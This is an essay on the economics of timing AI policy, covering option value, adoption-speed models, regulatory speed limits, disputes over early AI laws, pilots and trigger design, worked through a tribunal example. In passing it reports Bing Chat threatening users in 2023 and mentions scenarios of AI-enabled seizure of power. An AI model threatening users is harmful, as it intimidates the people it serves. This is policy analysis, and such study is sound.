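It is too early to conclude much from the data on AI and jobs. Employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15%, which is worrying partly because the transition to computers depended on young workers. The fall would be less worrying if they were finding work in other occupations, since that is how an economy adjusts, but this figure alone doesn't show whether they are.

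Chen also compared 22 broad groups of American occupations. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in groups more exposed to AI, by 6.5 percentage points for each unit on the exposure scale. But the gap was already 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and the remaining 2.7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Exposure had no clear link with employment.

### How waiting can make a change cheaper

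Delay can also lower the cost of a change, because AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

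The price in that example fell much faster than average. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that prices on five tests of mathematics, science and games have fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, which would give about a 47-fold fall in 18 months. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the fall slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years. At the slower rate, prices still fall almost fivefold a year. On some tests they hardly moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so an agency can't count on prices falling steadily.

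*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. An agency that always buys the best model may never benefit from the falling prices.

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt an AI service now if a better and cheaper one is weeks or months away. For most public institutions, though, AI fees are a small part of the cost of adjusting. A 13-fold fall in price saves less than 5% of a project's budget if fees make up 5% of it, compared with 74% if they make up 80%.

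AI can save far more when it replaces skilled labour. Suppose an agency wants an old computer program rewritten in a modern language, and programmers' pay makes up 80% of the budget. If better AI halves the time they need, the agency saves 40% of the budget, minus what it pays for the AI.

Waiting also lets an institution learn from others' mistakes, provided they have acted first. NIST's database of software flaws could not show which agency did each analysis, so anyone designing a shared catalogue of flaws today knows to record it.

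### Testing whether to wait another year

An institution can compare these forces for each task. Suppose it has T years left and is thinking of waiting one more. With squared costs, the shorter time multiplies the cost by T/(T − 1). If the change grows by a fraction g in that year, the cost also rises by (1 + g)². If better tools and other people's experience cut the cost of the task by a fraction f, that multiplies it by 1 − f. Waiting makes the task cheaper if

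(1 − f) × (1 + g)² × T/(T − 1) < 1

The table gives the smallest fall in cost, f, that would justify the wait.

| Years left | If the change doesn't grow | If it grows by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% |

Retraining caseworkers fails this test. Most of the budget pays for people's time, and if AI fees are 5% of it, f is about 5%. The tribunal should therefore start retraining early, even if it has ten years to do it.

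By contrast, the tribunal can rent as much computing as it needs to index 30 years of old case files with AI, so rushing costs almost nothing extra and p is close to 1. The T/(T − 1) term then disappears, and waiting saves money whenever the price falls faster than the number of files grows. The tribunal should leave most of the indexing until shortly before it needs the results, with enough time to check them.

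Building the new filing system falls in between. Suppose better programming tools cut its cost by 40% a year and the size of the job stays the same. Taking today's cost as 1, the cost per remaining year is 1/4 = 0.25 if the tribunal starts with four years left, 0.6/3 = 0.20 with three, 0.36/2 = 0.18 with two, and 0.216/1, or about 0.22, with one. Waiting two years is cheapest, at 28% less than starting immediately. The tribunal couldn't wait longer because the system takes 24 months to build and install.

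The 40% in that example is a guess, and an institution should be wary of taking f from a benchmark. In METR's early 2025 experiment, AI made experienced developers slower, which shows how wrong such a guess can be. An institution would get a better figure from a small trial on its own work, repeated every six months.

The test also includes only the cost of making the change, so the institution has to subtract any harm that happens in the meantime from the saving. An agency that puts off checking its software for security flaws until AI can do it cheaply may save a good deal of money, but any flaws will stay open to attackers until then.

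## Weighing the value of waiting against the cost of delay

The test for waiting another year assumes that the institution will need the change sooner or later. Often the institution can't be sure of that, so either acting or waiting may turn out to be a mistake. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when they debated whether to build on wild land.

### Where option value comes from

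Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea to environmental economics, as did Claude Henry in a separate article the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a tract of land. A government can develop the land now or preserve it and choose again later. Development is permanent. The government doesn't yet know what the land will be worth in the second period, but it will find out before it has to make its second choice. The option value is

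E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the future values of preserved and developed land, and E means the average over all possible futures.

Suppose preserved land will certainly be worth 50, while developed land is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. A government that must choose now gets 50 on average either way. If it can wait until it knows what developed land will be worth, it develops if the value is 100 and preserves otherwise, which gives 75 on average. The option value is the difference, 25, and a government that develops early gives it up.

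Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm can build a factory now, at a cost it can't recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Fisher shows that the two theories are mathematically the same. In both, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

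The theory allows for permanent steps. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

### When both the policy and the harm are permanent

In the land example, only development is permanent, so option value always counts in favour of waiting. In public policy, a new rule makes companies spend money they can't recover, and a legislature may struggle to repeal it, but the harm the rule is meant to prevent may also be permanent.

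Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example of a pollution policy with both problems. Society can pay $2 billion, either now or in ten years, to end certain emissions permanently. Each ton of accumulated pollution does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and then stay there.

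In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, acting now is worth $0.5 billion more than never acting, but waiting ten years is worth $87 million more than acting now. Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because society may never have to pay and otherwise pays ten years later, while the extra pollution costs $1.243 billion.

Either of two modest changes to the example would make it better to act now than to wait. The original example assumes that 2% of the pollution disappears naturally each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and the cost of waiting rises to $1.492 billion. Society should also act now if it could cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of the cost. Early action can therefore make sense when the harm is hard to reverse or when the policy can be cancelled with little loss.

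More uncertainty favours waiting, at least in Pindyck's example. If the damage turns out to be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Society would regret having acted only if the damage turned out to be low, and the lower the damage, the greater the regret. If the damage turned out to be high, society would want the policy anyway and could still adopt it in ten years. This reasoning fails when late action can't repair the harm, as when a secret has been stolen.

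Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that a policy's unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often matter more than the permanence of environmental damage. This may not hold for AI, because greenhouse gases build up over decades, while a system that finds software flaws can do damage within days. AI laws also aren't completely rigid. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, though companies that prepared for the original date can't recover all the money they spent.

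### A two-period rule

The tribunal can make the same comparison with simpler mathematics. Let p be the probability that the extra appeals are part of a sustained rise. Responding now costs C, and responding later costs mC, where m is the factor by which haste raises the cost. If the tribunal waits through a sustained rise, it also suffers harm H. Assume for now that waiting reveals whether the rise is sustained, and that a late response to a sustained rise is still worth making.

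If the tribunal acts now, it pays C whatever happens. If it waits, it pays H + mC with probability p, and otherwise nothing. It should act now when

p(H + mC) > C

Subtracting pC from both sides gives

p(H + (m − 1)C) > (1 − p)C

The left side is the average extra loss from waiting when a rise lasts, and the right side is the average waste from responding when it fades.

Suppose p = 0.5, C = 40 and H = 10, in units of £10,000. If a late response costs the same as an early one (m = 1), the left side is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the right side is 0.5 × 40 = 20, so the tribunal should wait. If a late response costs twice as much (m = 2), the left side rises to 0.5 × (10 + 40) = 25 while the right side stays at 20, so the tribunal should act now. With squared costs, m reaches 2 when waiting uses up half the time before the deadline.

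The break-even probability, C/(H + mC), is 40/50 = 0.80 when m = 1 and 40/90 = 0.44 when m = 2. So if haste doubles the cost, the tribunal should respond even when it thinks the surge is slightly more likely to fade than to last.

The tribunal might also recover some of its money if the appeals stop, for instance if it has hired staff on short contracts and rented computers. If it can recover 80% of the early cost, the expected waste falls from 20 to 0.5 × 8 = 4. That is less than 5, so acting now is cheaper even at m = 1. The table shows how likely a sustained rise must be for acting now to be cheaper.

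| | Nothing recoverable | 80% recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Late response costs the same (m = 1)** | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| **Late response costs twice as much (m = 2)** | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The rule changes when late action can't repair the harm. Let L be the further loss if the institution never responds to a sustained rise, or responds too late to help. The break-even probability is then C/(H + L). For a security agency with C = 40, H = 10 and L = 1,000, it is about 4%. The agency should therefore act even if it thinks the danger will probably never arrive, as long as the probability is above 4% and acting would prevent the loss.

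### When waiting doesn't settle the question

The two-period rule favors waiting because it assumes the tribunal will know the truth by the time it has to choose. Suppose instead that the tribunal learns nothing by waiting, with p = 0.5, C = 40, H = 10 and m = 1 as before, and L = 100. After the wait, it can still respond at a cost of 40, or do nothing and lose 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average. It responds, so its expected total cost, including harm from the delay, is 0.5 × 10 + 40 = 45, compared with 40 if it had acted at once.

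If waiting revealed the truth, the total would be only 0.5 × (10 + 40) = 25. The difference of 20 is the option value, which comes entirely from learning.

The tribunal's four-month persistence check falls between these cases because it gives the right answer about four times in five. If the tribunal responds only when the appeals pass the check, its average losses are 5 from the harm, 20 from responding half the time, and 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 from the lasting rises it misses.

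| What the tribunal learns by waiting | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 25 | 40 |
| The right answer 80% of the time | 35 | 40 |
| The right answer 70% of the time | 40 | 40 |
| Nothing | 45 | 40 |

A longer check isn't necessarily better. The seven-month check is wrong only about one time in nine, but if the harm grows in proportion to the wait, H rises to 17.5 and the total is about 34, barely below 35. If m = 2, even perfect knowledge leaves the total for waiting at 45, so no check could justify waiting.

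We may also learn very little just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which can happen without the project, from dependent learning, which requires doing at least some of it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land, but a company has to drill to find out whether oil lies under the seabed off California. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some of the project now. How much of it to do depends on how quickly the information arrives, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

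### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Most economic models that apply these ideas to AI are about how fast society should adopt it. They offer less guidance on when a legislature should pass a law or a tribunal should hire. Their conclusions differ mainly because of their different assumptions about how society learns.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a new technology's risk as time passes, however few people use it. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which grows faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ) until a disaster occurs.

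In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. If it arrived, half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. Under the best plan, the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first, and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

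Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because fast growth makes a short delay matter less in the long run. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. The model multiplies lasting damage by 1/(0.04 − growth rate), which is about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. With a 5% discount rate, the multiplier at 3.8% growth would be only 83. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the number of years.

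Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it was disastrous for democracy. A regulator can improve on this by barring the industries where the technology is most dangerous from using it until a set date and letting the rest decide when to adopt it.

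Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that harm shows up only when people use AI. In a model with two periods, AI brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely the regulator is to notice any harm before the second. If it can then withdraw AI, full adoption at the start is a worthwhile experiment when

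μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. (Gans's draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the proof give a plus.) Take b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. A regulator that couldn't learn would allow AI only if the chance of damage was below 33%. One that learns from use would accept a chance of up to 49%, because it could stop after one period.

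Gans then compares learning through use with learning in a laboratory, and reversible adoption with irreversible adoption. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. "Optimist" here means someone who expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

| | Society can withdraw AI later | Society can't withdraw AI later |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning through use** | Faster, unless harm is very likely | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
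| **Learning in a laboratory** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Institutions have to judge whether to learn about a technology's effects in the laboratory or from its use. Laboratories are good at finding the direct effects of a drug or a building material. Gans doubts that they can show how people will change their behaviour, such as how students will study once they have AI. But a laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws, and it would be reckless to give everyone the model to find out.

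In a 2023 working paper, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles compared what companies and society each gain from testing an algorithm under different regulations. Gans describes their "beta testing" as a form of learning that doesn't require real adoption, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class the paper as one about learning by doing. A trial with a few volunteers fits both descriptions reasonably well. If such a trial reveals most of the harm, Gans's case for rapid adoption becomes a case for a small early trial.

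Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning through use and learning through the passage of time in one model. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back once it has grown. They also assume that the company developing it knows at least as much as the regulator, but gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how far the company's interests differ from society's.

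The best policy in this model is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it has learned so far, and forbids the company to go further. Society has no reason to object if the company stays below the limit. The company is keener on expansion than society is, so any news bad enough to make the company hold back would make society want to hold back too.

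Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better result in the worst case than the speed limit. They also prove that, among the policies that do equally well, it is the only one the regulator will have no reason to abandon later. The proofs don't establish how high the limit should be or how anyone would enforce it, and a regulator without technical staff couldn't calculate the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight.

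A slower pace can also give institutions time to prepare and safety researchers time to find protections. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines how much that time is worth, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, developing AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, and regulators can accept up to 12 months of delay, which sets a 30-month deadline. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes about 17 months, even if a company devotes all its computing to it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

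Gan's most thorough schedule puts safety research first and development second. It cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on the forecasting group's judgements, since nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Even so, the calculation shows why anyone asking for more time also needs to say what researchers will do with it.

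Institutions planning their own response can misapply these models, because waiting means something different in them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that waits leaves the new technology unused and stays safe. But companies go on selling AI and people go on using it while a legislature waits to pass a law. Acemoglu and Lensman's concern about getting stuck with a harmful technology is therefore a reason to restrict the most dangerous uses early, though opponents of early AI laws use option value to argue for waiting.

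### The case for holding off

Will Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats the power to regulate as an option that a regulator can use now or keep until problems appear. Rinehart argues that when technology moves ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait, because a hurried law may address the wrong problem. In the meantime, more than 500 existing US federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI offer some protection, as do consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

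A separate paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), gives this some support. It finds that rules which apply after the event, particularly liability for damage, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. If existing law prevents some of the harm, H is smaller, and so is the expected loss from waiting. But in the two-period example with m = 2, halving H from 10 to 5 raises the break-even probability only from 0.44 to 0.47, because most of that loss comes from the more expensive late response. Existing law makes a bigger difference if it removes the need for a new response entirely.

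The best reply to Rinehart is that an option loses its value if its owner can't tell when to use it. A count of 500 documents doesn't show that anyone can apply them to an AI agent, especially given the shortage of technical staff that the United Nations panel found. Treating AI regulation as a set of options also doesn't always lead to Rinehart's conclusion. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat it as a set of options to delay, expand, revise or abandon, but they want policymakers to err on the side of caution because the possible harm is severe.

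In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from future AI models, was premature and that evidence of danger would produce a better law, probably a federal one. He wrote that anyone who rejects this view has to believe that models will leap from almost harmless to catastrophic, that nobody will control them properly, and that governments will stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happens. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

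Events in 2026 bear on all three. Ball thought a sudden leap was the most plausible, especially in hacking, and Anthropic's warning about Mythos is consistent with that. He expected companies to control their closed models, and Anthropic did hold Mythos back, but models anyone can download aren't far behind in cyber ability. Governments weren't indifferent either, but the American safety-testing bill stalled.

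Ball's third condition is therefore too strict. A government can care a great deal and still respond late, because its response takes a long time to prepare. Ball replies that the US government took control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and that emergency powers would let it seize an AI company's computers. Such a seizure would be fast, but also very blunt and expensive.

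Ball's three conditions may not have to be likely to justify acting now. If each has an even chance and they are independent, all three hold 12.5% of the time, well above the 4% break-even probability for the security agency whose losses could reach 1,000. They probably aren't independent, since a sudden leap gives a government less time to react, so the chance of all three could be higher. Ball can still reply that a badly aimed law wouldn't prevent the loss, in which case the calculation gives no reason to pass it. He also conceded that if radically new abilities were coming soon, society might well need new policies.

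Anton Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* in the summer of 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thought it was too early for comprehensive regulation, which would be badly aimed because nobody knew what kind of system it should cover. The EU first designed its AI Act for particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models at the last minute. Some of those rules measured a model by the computing power used to train it. Developers then began to get better results by giving models more computing power while they answered, so the EU had to adjust again.

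Acting early is less attractive if the rule may become obsolete. With m = 2, acting now costs 40 and waiting costs 45. Suppose that, if the rise is sustained, there is a one-in-four chance the tribunal will have to replace its early rule at the original cost. That adds 0.5 × 0.25 × 40 = 5 to the cost of acting now, making it the same as waiting. A legislature that thinks it is more likely than that to have to rewrite its law should hesitate, even if it is fairly sure that AI will keep improving.

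The weakness in Leicht's position is that each new kind of system may replace the last before anyone understands it, in which case a legislature that waits will be no better informed when it acts. Leicht sees this problem and warns that figures on jobs and growth may not show that a new kind of system matters until it is too late. For that reason, he opposed the ban on state laws. He also supported transparency rules and more capable government agencies, because these would be useful whichever kind of system came next.

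### The case against demanding evidence first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the information about their systems and have little reason to publish it. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A legislature that won't require disclosure until it has proof of danger could wait indefinitely if only disclosure would provide that proof.

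The evidence that reaches lawmakers may be lopsided. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and many have worked for or taken money from large technology companies. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research as a way to avoid regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

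The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. Casper and colleagues chose industries whose products turned out to be dangerous, so the people who asked for more evidence look bad in every case. A fair test would include false alarms, such as Hinton's warning about radiologists. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't list. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

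The more useful part of the paper is its distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, since those rules reduce it.

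They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how people use a system after its release. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine, while Britain and the United States met one each, by having a government institute that studies AI.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise sets its high standard only for "highly committal" policies. It also proposes a registry and incident reporting, though it doesn't say what regulators should do about them. Leicht wants transparency rules too, and even Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for the gravest risks. The two sides still disagree about bans and other binding limits, and about how much a legislature will learn if it postpones them.

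The best objection to Casper and colleagues is that reporting takes work. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is true of registering a model but less obviously true of all 15 measures together. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding measures, but that doesn't help a smaller company that has made no such promise. Reports are also useless if the regulator has no staff to read them.

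The tribunal's figures can be used for a rough estimate of what reporting is worth. Suppose a regulator faces the same costs, with m = 1, and would reach the right answer 60% of the time after waiting without reports from developers. Waiting would cost 45, so the regulator should act now for 40, just as it would if waiting taught it nothing. With reports, it would be right 80% of the time, and waiting would cost 35. The reports are therefore worth up to 5, an eighth of the cost of the full response. One or two reporting rules at 1 each would cost well under that, but fifteen would cost more than the reports are worth, so the legislature would have to pick the few that reveal the most.

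## Choosing what to do early and setting conditions for the rest

An institution can usually start some measures now, hold others ready, and decide in advance what conditions would trigger them. The order depends mainly on how long each measure takes to put in place and how hard it would be to undo.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow to put in place** | Start now: hire technical experts, open reporting channels, build the ability to test models | Split into stages: pass a comprehensive AI law, replace encryption built into hardware |
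| **Quick to put in place** | Start when needed: pay overtime, issue guidance, sort a queue by urgency | Prepare and hold: seize a company's computers, dismiss experienced staff, publish a security weakness |

Hiring experts comes first because a government cannot build expertise quickly. Even Britain's AI taskforce took 13 months to publish its first test results. If the danger never comes, the government can reassign the experts or let their contracts end.

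Measures that are quick to take but hard to reverse, by contrast, are better left until they are needed. Anyone who knows the details of a cryptographic weakness can publish them in an afternoon but cannot take them back. A government that may one day need to seize a company's computers can draft the order now, check that the law allows it and name the person who may sign it, but it gains little by signing early.

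Slow measures that are hard to reverse are difficult because the institution has to commit long before it knows enough. It is usually best to do the reversible parts first. The tribunal's filing system takes 24 months, including 11 to get the money and hire specialists. The tribunal can redirect money and people, but a half-built system is no use to anyone else. If the tribunal finishes those 11 months of work early, it needs only 13 months' warning to have a working system, and it can put off building until its figures justify it. The NSA staged its move to new encryption in the same way.

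Some measures can't be taken in stages. A device with a signature check built into its hardware either ships with the new method or never gets it, so the buyer has to decide based on probability, as in the two-period rule. A legislature has a little more flexibility because it can give a law an expiry date, but companies still won't recover what they spent on complying.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI build their strategy around the slow, reversible measures. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on being able to regulate well later.

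The published essay rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

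In a preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The argument works without it, since a pessimist has at least as much reason to want competent regulators. A weaker form of the argument also works without transformative AI, because a tribunal that expects only extra appeals still needs time to train caseworkers.

Most of the proposals are about information and people. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government office and publish the less sensitive parts. Winter and Bullock estimate that an American rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Governments would pay for more testing, set voluntary security standards for AI laboratories,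 and keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency.

The whistleblower proposal fills a gap in legal protection. California law protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law. The state's newer AI law, SB 53, also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to manage that risk. Releasing a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone would probably have been legal, so an engineer who reported such a plan might have had no protection.

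Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before any federal rules exist. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably wouldn't repeal such a ban or replace the state laws soon. The ban would therefore conflict with their preference for policies that can be undone quickly and keep choices open.

The capacity may never be used, but Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify the money many times over, given what is at stake. That reasoning would support almost any spending. The tribunal's figures support a more modest case. If a late response costs twice as much as an early one, the tribunal's cheapest choice is to act now for 40 (£400,000). If preparation removes the extra cost of haste, waiting to learn the truth costs 25 on average, so the preparation is worth up to 15, despite a 50% chance that nobody will need it.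 If the chance of a sustained rise is only 5%, preparation lowers the average cost of waiting from 4.5 to 2.5, so it is worth just 2.

Idle capacity also shrinks, because experts with nothing to do lose touch with the field or leave. Institutions can counter this by giving them useful work now, such as testing current models or helping other agencies buy AI sensibly.

The more worrying objection is that governments will misuse what they build. Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter article that a libertarian may see the strategy as giving the government a new tool and promising that it won't look for excuses to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and testing teams are hard to abuse, and that legislatures can supervise them. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning, because the government appeared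 to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

Leaving those powers out is reasonable, but a government could then have excellent information about a dangerous model and only its existing, rather blunt, powers to stop it. Someone who fears sudden catastrophe more than government abuse would want at least a narrow power that a court or legislature could end quickly.

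The strategy is weakest on when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock say governments should regulate when it "becomes clear" that they need to, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about when that has happened. The essay mentions rules that take effect only once a stated condition is met, and an institution that adopts the strategy needs to write rules of this kind.

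### What later AI could do instead

Institutions may also be able to leave some problems to more capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a future in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. Many people who expect this think the only preparation worth making is to work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend, because aligned AI could then solve everything else.

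MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to later AI. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today achieves little beyond the next few years. But they argue against deferring a problem that arrives before the AI that could solve it. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control any better AI that came later.

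They also argue against deferring when the chance to act will close early, which can happen in three ways:

- **Precedents.** Early rules tend to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years.
- **Time lags.** Negotiating a treaty or training officials takes years, and better AI may not shorten that much.
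- **The veil of ignorance.** Rivals can agree to share power while neither knows who will win. Each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of everything, but the eventual winner has no reason to make that deal.

Even when later AI could help, an institution may have to prepare now to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models already available to the public. Changing procurement and privacy rules takes time, and staff need practice before they can tell good AI advice from bad.

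The tests are useful even to someone who doubts that progress will be so fast. The tribunal can leave indexing old files to later AI, because waiting doesn't rule out any options. It should work out its first rule on AI-written appeals early, because lawyers and claimants will build their habits around it. The tests depend on later AI being reliable at the task, so an institution should be more reluctant to defer work whose results it couldn't check.

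### When a pilot is worth its cost

A pilot lets an institution act early without committing to the full change. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. The firm's gain in each period is its skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's capability. Waiting gives the firm access to better AI but doesn't improve its skill.

Suppose a firm has a skill of 0.8 and a system costs 2 to install. In the next period, AI capability will be either 1.4 or 2.2, with equal probability. Without a pilot, the firm can gain at most 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, which is less than the installation cost, so it never installs the system and waiting is worth nothing.

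A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill to 1.2. If capability reaches 2.2, the firm installs the system and gains 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64, which is 0.64 more than the installation cost of 2. If capability reaches only 1.4, the firm doesn't install. With a 0.5 chance of the higher capability, and money next period worth 95% as much as money today, the pilot is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.12, or about 0.18. But if the pilot raised skill only to 0.9, the best possible gain would be 1.98, less than the installation cost, and the firm would have wasted the 0.12.

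These values are Tewari's illustrations, except for the two possible futures and the weak pilot. Tewari values the pilot at 0.117 and waiting at 0.014 when there is a smooth range of futures around the same average. Deploying immediately loses 0.098 if the installed system captures a fifth of later improvements in AI, but gains 0.358 if it captures four-fifths. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay deploying a system that is hard to upgrade, and can also make the skills gained from a pilot more valuable.

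A pilot is therefore better than waiting only if what the organisation learns improves its later decision by more than the pilot costs. A polished demonstration of one model teaches little that lasts. The tribunal would learn more by finding out which appeals need human judgement, how to measure the quality of a summary, and whether its files are in good enough order for any AI to read, because those findings would still be useful after it changed models.

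Tewari's model concerns firms, and public bodies differ from them in two important ways. A firm that waits only forgoes profit, but claimants suffer while a tribunal waits. A firm can also abandon the idea, whereas a tribunal still has to decide its appeals. Tewari also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, which is rarely true. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may profit from wider adoption, although under the model waiting is the best choice in some cases.

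Tewari adds that every pilot needs a condition for turning it into a full deployment and another for abandoning it. Without them, a pilot can become a permanent expense because nobody decides to end it.

### Writing a trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a prepared response. "We will act if AI begins to affect jobs" isn't one, because nobody could say on a given day whether it had been met. A usable trigger has six parts:

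- **Indicator:** the thing to measure, such as monthly appeals.
- **Threshold:** the value that counts, and for how long it must last.
- **Measurer:** a named body, preferably one that neither gains nor loses when the trigger goes off.
- **Action:** something the institution already has the money, staff and legal power to do.
- **Deadline:** the number of days from the threshold to the action.
- **Condition for standing down:** the value at which the action ends.

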